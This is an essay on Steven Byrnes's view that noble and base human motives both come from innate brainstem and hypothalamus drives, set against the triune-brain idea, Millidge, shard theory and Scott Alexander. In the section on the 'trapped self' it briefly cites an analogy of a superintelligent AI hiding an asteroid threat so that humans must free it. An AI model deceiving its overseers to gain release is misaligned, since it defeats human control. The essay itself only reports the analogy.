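# Steven Byrnes on why noble and base motivations have the same source in the brain

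## The picture Byrnes rejects and the part of it he keeps

In the essay "(Brainstem, Neocortex) ≠ (Base Motivations, Honorable Motivations)", Steven Byrnes argues that people's noblest and lowest motives both come from innate drives that the hypothalamus and brainstem compute. He therefore rejects the popular story that honor and reason come from a civilized neocortex, which struggles to restrain an animal brainstem.

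The neocortex is the folded outer sheet of the mammalian brain, and it handles most perception, planning and reasoning. The brainstem joins the brain to the spinal cord. The essay uses "brainstem" loosely to include the hypothalamus, a small structure just above the brainstem that helps regulate hunger, thirst and body temperature.

Asterisk's *The sweet lesson of neuroscience* describes Byrnes as a physicist turned AI safety researcher. He published the essay on July 12, 2021 on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI. His interest in the brain comes from asking what an artificial general intelligence (AGI) would want if engineers built it on the brain's principles. An AGI is an AI able to learn and do the full range of things that people can.

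### Reinforcement learning and the two subsystems

Most of the essay's vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, a way of training a system by scoring what it does. The designer writes a reward function that turns what happens into a number, and the learner tries things out and shifts toward whatever brought higher numbers. A chess program might get 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for everything else.

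With a rule like that, the learner may play forty moves before it gets any score at all. Many learners therefore also build a value function, a running estimate of how much reward is still to come from the present position. Nobody writes the value function by hand; the learner works it out from experience. One standard way of correcting it after each move is

V(s) ← V(s) + α [ r + γV(s′) − V(s) ]

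Here V(s) is the old estimate for the position before the move, V(s′) is the estimate for the position after it, and r is the reward that arrived in between. The factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes distant reward count for less, and α sets how far each correction goes. Suppose the program rated a position at 0.2 and then reaches one it rates at 0.6, with no reward yet. If γ is 1 and α is 0.1, the bracket comes to 0.4 and the old estimate rises to 0.24. Over many games, these corrections carry information about wins and losses back to earlier positions, until the program "likes" a strong pawn structure even though the reward function doesn't include one. This preference is real in the sense that it drives the choice of moves, but it exists only because somebody decided that winning scores 1.

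Byrnes likes the idea that the brain has a part that learns and a hardwired part that steers the learning, much as a reward function steers a chess program. He rejects outright a second idea that people usually hold along with it, that curiosity and the love of justice live in the learning part while hunger and lust live in the hardwired part. The second idea doesn't follow from the first. A chess program also has a learning part and a reward function, and nobody supposes that the learning part has finer ambitions which the reward function keeps frustrating.

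Byrnes has since named the two parts the Learning Subsystem and the Steering Subsystem, in *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 3. Two subsystems*, which he last revised in January 2026. The Learning Subsystem takes up more than 90% of the human brain by volume and includes the cortex, hippocampus, striatum, amygdala and cerebellum. He claims that these structures all learn from scratch. Their outputs are random and useless to the animal early in life, and become useful only through learning within its lifetime. The Steering Subsystem is the rest of the brain, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, and is largely specified by the genome.

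Byrnes compares the contents of the Steering Subsystem to business logic, programmers' term for the part of a program that spells out specific practical rules. One rule might be to raise goosebumps when the body is cold. When the body is undernourished, another might trigger hunger, start rewarding the cortex for getting food, reduce growth and fertility, and dull pain. A squirrel's cortex and a human's run roughly similar learning algorithms, but the rules about reward lead one to learn squirrel things and the other human things. In an example Byrnes admits is oversimplified, the squirrel's brainstem rewards burying nuts in the fall, and the human brainstem rewards high social status.

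He reserves the term "innate drive" for the circuits that hold such rules. In *Social drives 1* he guesses that humans have dozens of them, and warns that they may not match any familiar concept. A desire, by contrast, is learned. It attaches to a concept that was active in the mind just before a reward arrived, so that the concept itself now seems good. Wanting to get out of debt and wanting a particular brand of chocolate are both desires. So Byrnes can say that the Learning Subsystem is full of desires, as long as none of them originated there.

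Byrnes's best evidence for two subsystems is that the brain processes its senses twice. Visual signals go to the visual cortex, in the Learning Subsystem, and also to the superior colliculus, in the brainstem. Byrnes thinks a good engineer would do the same, though some neuroscientists see the duplication as clumsy design left behind by evolution. Mice run from an expanding dark blob overhead, which is often a bird of prey, and learning to do so by trial and error would be too dangerous. But if the cortex learns from scratch, the genome cannot wire the escape reaction to it, because no one can know in advance which of its neurons, if any, will come to represent dark blobs. The detector has to sit somewhere that the genome can lay out neuron by neuron. The argument is good, but it depends on the cortex learning from scratch, which Byrnes treats as a hypothesis with evidence behind it, not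 as settled neuroscience.

### The lizard brain and its critics

Many readers will be reminded of the "triune brain", an old theory from the neuroscientist Paul MacLean. He proposed that the human brain consists of three layers that evolution added one on top of another. The lowest was a "reptilian" brain, made up of the brainstem and basal ganglia. Around it was the limbic system, which included the hippocampus, amygdala and hypothalamus and supposedly gave mammals their emotions. The neocortex came last and brought speech and abstract thought. McGill University's *You do not have lizard brain* traces the theory to 1959 and credits the astronomer Carl Sagan with making it famous. The theory suited an old intuition that everyone is still a reptile under the veneer of civilization. Scientific American's *Revenge of the Lizard Brain* illustrates this intuition with the scene in *Fear and Loathing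 in Las Vegas* where a room of casino patrons turns into giant lizards.

Neurobiologists have known since the 1990s that the theory is false, but psychology textbooks have kept teaching it. McGill University cites a count of 20 introductory psychology textbooks in which most discussed the evolution of the brain, and almost all of those taught the lizard brain as fact. Joseph Cesario, David Johnson and Heather Eisthen wrote *Your Brain Is Not an Onion With a Tiny Reptile Inside* (2020) to bring psychologists up to date. They argue against the beliefs that evolution added newer brain structures on top of older ones and that the newer structures brought complex psychology and flexible behavior.

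The comparative evidence goes against both. The earliest vertebrates, half a billion years ago, already had precursors of all three of MacLean's layers. One was the pallium, the sheet of tissue that later developed into the neocortex, the hippocampus and part of the amygdala in mammals. Reptiles and birds also have a pallium, and in birds it seems to use circuits much like those of the mammalian neocortex, in a different spatial arrangement. Tegan McCaslin, an independent researcher, compared birds with primates and found no obvious difference in intelligence for the same number of neurons. The supposedly old parts of the brain also grew along with the neocortex, and the human cerebellum and thalamus have expanded enormously.

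Byrnes agrees with the critics and calls the triune brain rubbish. He complains that people who should know better still say "lizard brain", or even "monkey brain", as Elon Musk has done, although monkeys have a neocortex. He also admits that his own scheme looks suspiciously like MacLean's. This is partly because the writings of Jeff Hawkins helped push him toward it. Hawkins, a computer engineer who founded the neuroscience company Numenta, speaks openly of an "old brain" and a "new brain".

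Byrnes avoids the criticism by sorting brain structures only by whether they learn from scratch. MacLean sorted them by supposed age, and so does Hawkins, who counts everything outside the neocortex as old. Several structures fall into a different group under Byrnes's criterion.

| Structure | MacLean | Hawkins | Byrnes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neocortex | Neocortex | New brain | Learning Subsystem |
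| Hippocampus and amygdala | Limbic system | Old brain | Learning Subsystem |
| Basal ganglia | Reptilian brain | Old brain | Learning Subsystem, for the most part |
| Hypothalamus | Limbic system | Old brain | Steering Subsystem |
| Brainstem | Reptilian brain | Old brain | Steering Subsystem |

He settled on this line gradually. In *My computational framework for the brain* he still divided the brain into "neocortex" and "subcortex", though he already grouped the hippocampus and parts of the thalamus, basal ganglia and cerebellum with the neocortex, as supporting parts. A year after writing *Inner alignment in the brain*, he added a note that replaces "subcortex" with "hypothalamus and brainstem" and puts almost everything else on the other side. He wrote the 2021 essay while his view was still changing, which is partly why its title opposes brainstem to neocortex.

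Byrnes thinks neither subsystem is older than the other. In his view, the first vertebrates had a simple learning algorithm in their early cortex and a simple brainstem and hypothalamus to steer it. He is inclined to trace both subsystems back further, to the common ancestor of humans and insects some 700 million years ago. Fruit flies have a structure called the mushroom body that learns about odors, and a separate one, the lateral horn, that also receives odor signals. This fits his rule that each subsystem needs its own senses. He says he knows very little about the common ancestor itself.

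Byrnes keeps the old story's link between human intelligence and the size of part of the brain. The telencephalon, a region that roughly coincides with the cortex and striatum, makes up 87% of the human brain, 79% of a chimpanzee's, 77% in certain parrots, 51% of a chicken's, 45% of a crocodile's and 22% of a frog's. Byrnes infers that flexible intelligence needs a massively enlarged Learning Subsystem. The parrots support this especially well, since MacLean's model has no place for an intelligent bird, but six proportions are only suggestive.

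The objections of Cesario, Johnson and Eisthen do not apply to the idea Byrnes keeps, because he makes no claim about layers or their order. His idea depends instead on how the cortex gets its knowledge. If the genome turned out to lay down a good deal of specific knowledge there, the line between the two subsystems would blur.

### The trapped self and the monkey's blank check

Byrnes names two recent encounters with the idea he rejects. One is Hawkins's book *A Thousand Brains* (2021), which also contains a good statement of the idea he keeps. Hawkins asks the reader to imagine a conversation between the old brain and the neocortex. The old brain says it is hungry. The neocortex answers, calmly and without any preference, that it knows of two places with food, one along a river and the other across a field where tigers live. The old brain associates tigers with danger, so at the word "tiger"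 it releases chemicals that amount to an order to drop that plan. In this scene, the neocortex supplies a map and the old brain supplies all the motivation. Hawkins writes in chapter 10 that the neocortex's model of the world "by itself has no goals or values".

In chapter 16, Hawkins writes that "we" are the intelligent model of ourselves in the neocortex, trapped in a body largely under the control of "an ignorant brute, the old brain". We can imagine a better future, but the old brain may ruin it, so he thinks people should use their intelligence to thwart it. The view is appealing because greed and tribal hatred do threaten civilization, they look like things animals might feel, and people deplore them by thinking. But Byrnes points out in *Two subsystems* that this contradicts the earlier chapter. If "we" are the neocortex's model, and the model has no goals or values, then "we" cannot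 want a better future or try to thwart the old brain. Byrnes thinks Hawkins sorted motives by how they feel from the inside, assigning the welcome desires to the cortex and the unwelcome ones to the brainstem. Psychologists call a desire ego-syntonic when it feels like one's own, as wanting to unravel the secrets of the universe does, and ego-dystonic when it feels like an intrusion, as hunger does to a dieter.

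The other work, an older LessWrong post titled "The AI Alignment Problem Has Already Been Solved(?) Once", gives a more elaborate version of the idea. It compares a person who keeps failing to go to the gym, and so pays in advance for a training program to make the thought of wasted money get them there, with a benevolent superintelligent AI under human control that conceals an approaching asteroid until the humans have no choice but to set it free. The post treats these as the same maneuver. On this account, the cortex evolved as a tool for the "monkey brain", which gave it narrow tasks and controlled it closely, then allowed it more freedom as it became more useful. Willpower was a "forced concession" that let the cortex act in ways the monkey brain could not follow, because the results were usually good. When the monkey brain withholds that freedom, the result is akrasia, the failure to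 do what one judges best, and the cortex looks for a workaround, such as turning dull work into a game.

This author describes the cortex as serving someone else's ends at first, and grants that evolution shaped its goals to match the monkey's. That much is close to Byrnes's view. But by the end the cortex has long-term goals that it calls its own, and it earns the monkey's trust only as a means to them. Neither this post nor Hawkins's chapter offers evidence that any motive begins in the cortex. Both authors infer that some do from the experience of inner conflict, which Byrnes grants is real and needs explaining.

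His essay grew out of comments on these two works. Under the monkey-brain post, he wrote that he strongly agreed with setting the neocortex against the older parts of the brain, but not with treating willpower as the neocortex doing its own thing and akrasia as the rest of the brain overruling it. He said that all motivations, including noble ones, came from below the cortex. In a discussion of Hawkins, a reader suggested that Hawkins's "new brain" motivations were really the motivations of a person's self-image. Byrnes doubted that Hawkins would accept the phrase "new brain motivations" and thought he would probably deny that any exist. Byrnes would deny it too. In his reply he compared wanting candy with wanting to be a person children admire, and called the two "algorithmically the same kind of thing". He later added a note thanking the reader for the comment, which had prompted him to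 finish and publish an old draft.

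## The argument that every motivation starts from innate drives

Byrnes denies that any motive begins in the cortex because of how he thinks motivation works in general. His argument has three premises:

1. People keep or drop each thought according to how good or bad their brain scores it.
2. A system that learns from scratch has no preferences until something scores its thoughts.
3. The original scores come from hardwired circuits in the Steering Subsystem.

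If all three are true, every motivation traces back to those circuits, and the love of justice is no exception.

A "thought" here is whatever the cortex is currently representing, such as a plan, an idea or a memory. In the 2021 essay, Byrnes supposes that people have a new thought about five times a second and that the brainstem issues a reward for each. In later texts he usually calls this reward "valence", the brain's overall running judgment of whether the current thought is good or bad. A thought with positive valence persists and can move muscles or bring up further thoughts, while the cortex replaces a thought that has negative valence.

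Someone choosing between the gym and a café compares them by thinking of one and then the other. Byrnes believes the two thoughts can't occur at once, because each involves activity across nearly the whole cortex and the two patterns would interfere. He cites recordings by Johnson and Redish (2007) from the hippocampus of rats, which suggest that a rat at a fork in a maze imagines first one route and then the other. This is evidence that thoughts alternate, but not that valence determines which one prevails. Byrnes also accepts that valence isn't the only influence on thoughts. Nobody can decide to see a cat that isn't there, and a bad itch holds people's attention whether they like it or not.

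The premise about learning from scratch depends on a difference between predicting and choosing. The cortex can learn a great deal by predicting sensory input, because the next input soon shows whether the prediction was right. Choices don't get the same kind of correction. An animal that spends too long looking for food and too little looking for a mate gets no error signal from the world, and natural selection acts on the mistake only over generations. Something inside the animal therefore has to evaluate its choices sooner, and Byrnes thinks evolution put that mechanism in the hypothalamus and brainstem. The writer of the Asterisk essay had made a similar proposal in 2016, that evolution built many specific scoring rules to train different parts of the cortex.

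### How a simple circuit can judge a complicated plan

Byrnes often calls the brainstem stupid. It has no concept of debt, popularity or soy sauce. To explain how it could still favor a plan to get healthy or to protest against an injustice, he proposes a set of learned predictors, perhaps hundreds or thousands of them, which he calls Thought Assessors. Each one learns to predict a single signal from the Steering Subsystem. One might predict salivation, another crying and another valence. Their combined output is a "scorecard", which reduces any thought to a standard list of quantities that hardwired circuits can use.

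Byrnes illustrates this learning with a slice of prinsesstårta, a Swedish cake. When he first bit into it, the taste signals went to both his cortex and his brainstem, where hardwired circuits set off salivation, hormones and other reactions. The predictors had predicted something milder, so correction signals adjusted them. A predictor can use any activity in the cortex as input, including that of the neurons that happened to represent this particular cake. From then on, just thinking about eating it raised the predictions.

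Suppose that two years later he thinks of phoning a bakery to order the same cake for next week, but he happens to feel nauseous. On Byrnes's model, the decision goes like this:

1. The cortex produces the thought "I'll order the cake".
2. The predictors turn it into a scorecard, with a high guess for valence and a weak prediction that eating will follow.
3. Hardwired circuits combine the scorecard with signals from the body. Because he is nauseous, the prediction of eating counts against the plan.
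4. If the final valence is still positive, the thought persists and he makes the call. If it is negative, another thought takes its place.

The brainstem doesn't need a concept of a cake, a bakery or next week. A plan to defend a friend from a false accusation could get its score in the same way, if similar thoughts had previously led to innate reactions that make loyalty or fairness feel good.

The innate reaction to cake is fairly obvious, though, while nobody has identified the one behind the love of justice. Byrnes says science also doesn't know which innate circuits are responsible for much humbler motives, such as his wanting sometimes to do a silly dance in front of a mirror. The scorecard therefore shows that a simple circuit could steer a person toward justice, which answers the objection that this is impossible, but it doesn't show that such a circuit exists.

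### The hunger striker, MuZero, mice and Hume

Byrnes rewrote his defense of the argument in June 2026. The new version begins with someone on a hunger strike for freedom, who might say that the desire to eat comes from instinct and the desire for freedom from reason. Byrnes replies that both come from innate drives, which conflict in this case. He asks why the striker cares about freedom rather than, say, ironing the wrinkles out of dollar bills. If the answer is that freedom leads to something else, he asks why the striker cares about that. The chain has to end at something that simply feels good or bad, and he says this feeling must come from an innate drive. *Two subsystems* makes the same point with a person who insists that you really ought to put pebbles in your ears.

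The regress shows that a chain of reasons has to end somewhere, but not that it has to end at something innate. Years of political life might have made freedom feel good in its own right, in which case the striker's reasons would end at freedom. Byrnes accepts that this happens. He thinks his social drives and circumstances taught him to value integrity, and he now feels some pull toward it even when he is sure nobody would catch him cheating. To trace a desire like that to an innate drive, he has to ask what caused it rather than what justifies it. The answer depends on the premise that the cortex learns from scratch, so the hunger striker example illustrates the argument but doesn't independently support it.

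Byrnes next defends the argument with the example of MuZero, a Google DeepMind program that learned chess, Go and Atari games without being told the rules. He says that if its reward were always zero, it would produce random outputs forever and would never start fighting for justice. This is because, when r is zero, the formula for correcting a value function pulls V(s) toward γV(s′) at each correction. If γ is below 1, the estimates all shrink toward zero, until no position looks better than any other.

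This is good evidence that such a learner needs some reward, but it doesn't show that the reward fixes what the learner finally values. A program rewarded for collecting coins that always lay at the right-hand edge of the screen might learn to head right whether or not there was a coin. MuZero is also an imperfect stand-in for the cortex, which learns by predicting a world full of other people. Byrnes loosely compares this learning to how a language model learns to predict the next word. A language model trained only to do that, with no reward, can still write a passable speech in favor of justice. It may not want justice, but its output isn't random. In Byrnes's model, prediction alone can't drive action because valence controls which thoughts survive, and the MuZero example relies on that assumption.

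Byrnes says that researchers studying rodents have been as successful at finding small groups of cells in the hypothalamus for parenting and sociability as for aggression. In *Functional identification of an aggression locus in the mouse hypothalamus* (2011), Dayu Lin, David Anderson and colleagues used light to activate neurons in one small region of the hypothalamus in male mice. The mice attacked females, castrated males and even an inflated glove. When the researchers silenced the region, males attacked other males less.

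Zheng Wu, Catherine Dulac and colleagues (2014) studied a nearby region in *Galanin neurons in the medial preoptic area govern parental behaviour*. Virgin male mice often attack pups, but activating one type of neuron in this region made them groom the pups instead. Destroying many of these neurons badly impaired parental care. Ding Liu, Dulac and colleagues (2025) studied the need for company in *A hypothalamic circuit underlying the dynamic control of social homeostasis*. Mice that were isolated and then reunited with others were unusually sociable for a while, much as an animal eats more after a fast. One group of hypothalamic neurons was active during isolation and another during the reunion. The need for company was not satisfied without touch.

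These results count against the view that rage belongs to the old parts of the brain and tenderness to the cortex, since both involve cells in the hypothalamus. The 2025 study comes closest to what Byrnes means by an innate drive, because it concerns a need that builds up and then subsides, like hunger. But he has to extrapolate from mice to people, and from grooming pups to caring about strangers' rights. Activating a group of cells and seeing a behavior shows that the cells can produce it, but the behavior may also have other sources.

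Byrnes's last defense is Hume's law, the principle that statements about what is cannot by themselves imply what ought to be. Without the Steering Subsystem, he argues, the cortex could only build a model of what is, so it could never arrive at an "ought". He grants that some philosophers reject the law. Even if it is true, it restricts what people can validly infer, and a brain might acquire its goals without inferring them. It could learn as a fact which actions other people call right, and its planning machinery could then choose those actions.

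Byrnes can fairly ask why the machinery would choose actions people call right over ones they call wrong. His best evidence that moral knowledge isn't enough to motivate people comes from high-functioning sociopaths, a couple of whom he has known very well. In *Two subsystems* he says they can correctly answer quiz questions about honor and justice but aren't motivated by either. Knowing a couple of people is weak evidence, but it bears on the right question, which is what makes people act on moral knowledge.

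### Where a learned motive comes from and where it is now

The most serious objection comes from Byrnes's own model. A predictor in the striatum predicts the valence of each thought, and the Steering Subsystem then sends out the actual valence. Often the actual valence is just a copy of the prediction, which Byrnes calls "defer-to-predictor mode". In "override mode", hardwired circuits set the valence regardless of the prediction.

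A reader asked whether, when the hardwired part defers to the learned part, all the information used to decide which thoughts to keep comes from the learned part, even though the signal passes through hardwired circuits. Byrnes answered that, within the limits of the model, "basically yes". This is a large concession because he also thinks long-term planning relies mainly on the learned guess. People usually call a motive noble when it guides them over months or years, as in a campaign against an unjust law, so the hardwired part is likely to be deferring when people act on noble motives. The 2021 essay's formula, "Motivations come from rewards. Rewards are calculated in the brainstem", is too simple for such cases.

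The hardwired circuits can still override a learned guess. Mike Robinson and Kent Berridge (2013) taught rats that a metal lever signalled a squirt of disgustingly salty water, and the rats learned to avoid the lever. The researchers then made the rats short of salt for the first time. As soon as the rats saw the lever again, they rushed to it and gnawed it, although they had never tasted water that salty without disgust. In Byrnes's terms, the learned guess was that the lever was bad, but another predictor signalled salt, and hardwired circuits that detected the shortage overruled the guess. He doubts that the circuits always either defer to the guess or override it completely, and suspects that the brain may take a weighted average.

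The predictor also learns only a limited amount while the hardwired part defers to it. In *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 5. The “long-term predictor”, and TD learning*, Byrnes describes an ancient worm that digs for many minutes in surroundings that hardly change. While the hardwired part defers, the predictor receives its own output back as the correct answer. There is no error to learn from, so the length of the digging doesn't affect what the predictor eventually learns. When circumstances change, a later guess can correct an earlier one, as in the chess example, but this only passes existing value from one situation to another, and new value has to come in through the hardwired circuits.

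A motive can come from one part of a system and be stored in another. The chess program's preference for a strong pawn structure came from its reward rule but is now stored in its value function. If the programmers stopped all learning and deleted the reward rule, the program would still protect its pawns. A judge's devotion to fairness may likewise be stored in learned connections, decades after the innate reactions that first made fairness appealing.

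If the cortex and striatum do learn from scratch, then every motivation does start from innate drives, because nobody would want anything unless those drives had scored something first. The claim that hardwired circuits decide on every thought holds only in a weaker form, since they can always intervene but often add nothing. It doesn't follow that innate drives determine what a person ends up valuing, because people with similar drives can come to love different causes after living different lives.

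### Accounts in which people learn most of their values

Beren Millidge, who has worked in neuroscience and machine learning, credits Byrnes with inspiring many of his ideas but gives innate drives a smaller role. In *Computational anatomy of human values* (2023), he argues that values are mainly concepts people pick up from their culture, largely through language, and that innate drives influence them only loosely. He warns that much of this is speculative and some is almost certainly wrong.

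On Millidge's account, satisfying hunger and thirst is strongly rewarding, but people in rich countries do it easily, and innate reward then gives them little guidance about what to do next. So they fall back on asking "What should I do?" Their cortex has learned from other people's words and behavior what "should" is usually associated with. The prefrontal cortex, which does much of the brain's planning, can then bypass the reward system by looking for actions that fit those associations, much as one might prompt a language model.

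The cortex sends input to the brain areas that release dopamine, a chemical that carries reward signals. Millidge thinks a learned concept such as justice can therefore start to act as a reward and train later behavior. Approval also spreads between ideas that often appear together. Someone who likes one political position and keeps hearing it alongside another may come to like both, even if neither implies the other.

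If Millidge is right about the bypass, people don't keep or drop every thought according to its innate or learned score, and Byrnes's first premise is too strong. But Millidge's account also depends on innate reward at the start. He says reward trains the prefrontal cortex to plan, and children learn to care about moral concepts partly because adults reward them for acting on them. He and Byrnes mostly disagree about how much innate reward still matters in well-fed adults.

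Byrnes replied to Millidge that people who are neither hungry nor cold still want social status, and that impressing one's friends is as much an innate reward as eating. He also doubted that words themselves are important, since people can easily value one meaning of a word and not another. Millidge agreed that status is rewarding even to people whose other needs are met, and explained that by "linguistic" he meant abstract concepts in general. He still doubted that the drive for status directly explains almost everything people do. Byrnes agreed that it doesn't do so directly, and gave his own attachment to integrity as an example. They left open how often innate social rewards occur in a comfortable adult's life, and neither offered a measurement.

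Shard theory comes from Quintin Pope, then a computer science PhD student, and Alex Turner, then a postdoctoral researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022) describes values as "shards" that influence decisions in particular contexts. Reward forms shards by strengthening whatever thoughts came before it. If a friend's smile is rewarding, for example, a person becomes more likely to decide to spend time with the friend or tell a joke in similar situations.

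Pope and Turner's main example is a baby who drinks apple juice. An innate circuit rewards the taste of sugar, and this strengthens the thoughts that led to the drink, such as "grab the pouch in front of me". As the baby comes to understand its surroundings, it also learns to turn around for a pouch behind it. The baby ends up wanting juice rather than activity in its sugar circuit, because no thought about the circuit ever led to a drink. An adult with the same desire might refuse a wire in the brain that stimulated the circuit directly, because accepting it would mean drinking less juice. The example describes how a learned value can differ from the reward that produced it, which the MuZero case leaves out.

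Pope and Turner's theory supports Byrnes's account of where motivations come from, since it also assumes that most of the cortex starts out more or less random and that hardwired reward shapes what a person comes to want. Byrnes suspects that the theory drew heavily on his own writing about learning from scratch. He disagrees with Pope and Turner's description of the innate reward circuitry as "crude". He thinks describing it would take perhaps thousands of lines of code, while describing everything an adult likes would take millions or billions. The genome has only about 25,000 genes and the brain has around 100 trillion synapses, so he finds it obvious that genes don't specify each liking separately. Part of the dispute is about terms, because what Pope and Turner call values are what he calls desires. He adds that innate reward changes with age, as when the sex drive increases at puberty.

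The influence of genes on personality is a possible objection to all these accounts. In *Heritability, Behaviorism, and Within-Lifetime RL*, Byrnes accepts that people's genes significantly predict their personalities, while parenting within the normal range makes little difference. He reconciles this with his view that people learn their goals and preferences within their lifetimes by supposing that genes vary the innate rewards, and that people gradually find the ideas and ways of life that suit theirs. This could explain why the heritability of behavioral traits tends to rise with age. A child with an innate leaning toward authoritarian politics may never hear the case for it, but an adult probably will, and will find it persuasive. The rise with age also gives Byrnes some evidence against Millidge, because it suggests that innate rewards keep shaping people's values long after childhood.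 But heritability measures differences between people in the same population, so it can't show how much people owe to values that their culture teaches everyone.

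## Why it feels as if reason is fighting appetite

A dieter looking at candy may describe a fight between reason and appetite, but someone who is both hungry and sleepy usually doesn't. If the desire to eat the candy and the desire to stick to the diet both come from innate drives, Byrnes has to explain why only the second feels like reason, and why people so often use willpower to support it.

Byrnes explains this feeling by distinguishing the thought of doing something from the self-reflective thought of oneself doing it. The thought of eating candy brings a sweet taste to mind, while the thought of oneself eating it brings to mind a broken diet, and perhaps having to admit it or lie when someone asks. A dieter can like the taste and still dislike the idea of being someone who gave in. Homework is often the reverse, since a student may find it dull but like the idea of being someone who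 does it.

Byrnes calls a motive noble when the thought of oneself doing something is attractive, even if the thing itself isn't. He calls it base when the thing is attractive but the thought of oneself doing it isn't. These definitions describe how people feel about their motives, not whether the motives are morally good. Someone whose friends admire hard drinking could have a noble motive, in this sense, for drinking heavily.

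### How the cortex looks for an acceptable plan

The Steering Subsystem has no access to the future, so it can respond only to how the cortex currently represents a plan. "I will go to the gym" may have negative valence because of the effort, while "I will go to the gym and be healthy" has positive valence, although both describe the same trip. People tend to attribute the motive to the cortex because the cortex produced the better description. In Byrnes's model, though, the appeal of health and the dislike of effort both depend on the Steering Subsystem.

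Descriptions also affect choices about money. People are usually more willing to wait for a payment if they see its date instead of the number of days until it arrives. *The date/delay effect in intertemporal choice* (2024) studied this effect with brain scans and eye tracking.

The scores in this table are invented, based on the assumptions that the valences of the two thoughts simply add together and that staying home scores 0.

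| Situation | Going to the gym | Being healthy | Total | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rested | −4 | +6 | +2 | Goes |
| Tired | −9 | +6 | −3 | Stays home |
| Rested, after many pairings | −4 | +3 | −1 | Stays home |

When the person is tired, the plan fails, but being healthy is still an attractive thought, so the cortex keeps returning to it and looking for another plan for achieving it. There is no way to get healthy on the couch. The cortex might add thoughts of keeping a commitment and impressing friends with a flat stomach, but if these are worth only another +2, the total is still −1. The person stays on the couch, feeling that their reason wants health and something more primitive won't allow it. Byrnes thinks this feeling is misleading, because the search would never have started without the positive valence of health.

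The same process can work in the other direction. Byrnes imagines that he has decided to go to the gym and is waiting ten minutes for it to open. The thought of staying on the couch appeals to him, so his cortex looks for more reasons to stay. He might drop a weight on his foot at the gym, and he would have to talk to Tony, whom he hates, at the entrance. If most inner struggles were like this, people might think the cortex was lazy and the brainstem loved exercise.

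Byrnes thinks searches for ways to satisfy an appetite are unusual because most of them end quickly. Suppose he is late for an appointment and wonders whether he could still stop for candy. Looking for a way means keeping the candy in mind, which reminds him that he promised himself not to eat it and that his pants may stop fitting. These thoughts have negative valence, so the cortex drops the search within a fraction of a second. A search for a way to get healthy mostly brings up pleasant thoughts, so it can go on until it succeeds or becomes frustrating. When people try to remember making themselves do something, they remember the long searches, and most of those had noble aims.

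Addiction is a difficult case for this explanation. A smoker who is ashamed of smoking may still spend an hour working out how to get cigarettes. Byrnes suggested to a reader that, during a craving, the brain scores any plan that doesn't lead to smoking much lower, and that some mechanism may also keep forcing attention onto the discomfort. These effects could keep the smoker searching, but then unpleasant thoughts about oneself don't reliably end a search for something base.

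The last row of the table shows what Byrnes calls "guilt by association". Pairing health with the gym makes the gym easier to face, but it also teaches the brain's predictors that health involves exertion, so the thought of health becomes less attractive. Similarly, nobody can get through 500 unpleasant tasks by telling themselves before each one that they keep their commitments, because the idea of keeping commitments becomes unpleasant too. One reader found that a favorite song made studying easier for a while, but eventually the song began to feel unpleasant.

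The gym's own score stays at −4 in the table, although the same learning might also make the gym more attractive, as it seems to for people who come to enjoy exercise. Byrnes doesn't say when one effect should outweigh the other.

### Scott Alexander's rival model

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, thinks base and noble motives do come from different places. A few months before Byrnes's essay, Alexander (2021) proposed in *Toward A Bayesian Theory Of Willpower* that three processes compete to decide what a person does: a bias toward staying still, a reinforcement learner that favors whatever has brought the most reward in the past, and conscious reasoning about the right thing to do.

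Each process supplies "evidence" to the basal ganglia, which weigh it and choose the action that seems most valuable. Alexander thinks they do this by Bayes's rule, the standard formula for updating a belief:

P(A|B) = P(A) × P(B|A) / P(B)

Here A might be the hypothesis that homework is the best thing to do now, and B the evidence from conscious reasoning. P(A) is the probability of the hypothesis before that evidence, and P(A|B) is its probability afterward. The bias toward staying still acts like a low starting probability for anything that requires movement. Alexander doesn't put numbers into the formula, so it is more an analogy than a calculation.

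He proposes that dopamine represents the strength of the evidence. Stimulants such as Adderall increase dopamine in the frontal cortex, where he thinks conscious reasoning mainly happens, so they make the case for homework more convincing than the case for video games. Antipsychotics reduce dopamine. Patients on doses so high that doctors no longer use them might sit motionless, without getting up to eat or even shifting to avoid pressure sores. *Toward A Bayesian Theory Of Willpower* also explains why some alcoholics quit only after they "hit bottom". Alcohol is so reinforcing for them that only overwhelming evidence against drinking can outweigh it.

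The model explains how reasoning might lose to habit, but not why Alexander's student wants the good job that homework is supposed to lead to. Even if the brain weighs two processes against each other, as Alexander says, both could still depend on innate drives, as Byrnes says.

### Alexander's objections and Byrnes's replies

In the comments on Byrnes's essay, Alexander argued that if stimulants make noble choices easier, while alcohol, tiredness, illness and stress make them harder, noble and base motives probably have different sources. Byrnes replied that the brainstem always subtracts points from plans that need mental concentration. It subtracts more when a person is tired, and stimulants have the opposite effect. Noble plans often need concentration, and so does the search for a better way to frame them. He added that a very drunk person may be unable to concentrate on anything, whatever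 their motivation. He admitted that he doesn't know why the brain would have evolved to penalize concentration.

This reply is a real explanation because it makes a different prediction from Alexander's. If tiredness weakens noble motives as such, a tired person should be less willing to make a charitable donation that takes one click. If tiredness makes people more averse to effort, the person should be nearly as willing to donate as before, but less willing to cook an elaborate dessert. Westbrook and colleagues (2020), in *Dopamine Promotes Cognitive Effort by Biasing the Benefits versus Costs of Cognitive Work*, provide some independent support for the idea that dopamine affects how people weigh effort. Byrnes's account of drunkenness is weaker because it needs an extra assumption.

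Alexander also doubted that noble thoughts are the more pleasant ones. He finds the thought of staying in a warm bed lovely, while his thoughts about the gym are more like "Ugh, I guess I have to". Byrnes answered that if someone does go to the gym, something about going must have appealed to them. This mostly redescribes the choice, because it infers the appeal from the action that the appeal is supposed to explain. Byrnes reasoned the same way when another reader suggested that hunger and fear are usually stronger than honesty, replying that whichever desire wins was the stronger one at that moment.

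His better answer was that the pleasures of staying in bed are obvious at once, while the benefits of the gym come to mind only after further thought. If so, reminding people of those benefits just before they choose should make them more likely to go, which an experiment could test.

Hunger seemed to Alexander much like what a lizard feels. Candy also brings its reward immediately, while the gym may take months. Byrnes urged him to see the desire for respect from people one respects as an animal instinct too. He said he would happily blame his brainstem for a binge, but would feel insulted if someone said it had made him do something that delighted his favorite people. Someone at the gym can also enjoy imagining right away how impressed their friends will be. This answers the point about timing, but the claim that the wish for respect is innate needs separate evidence.

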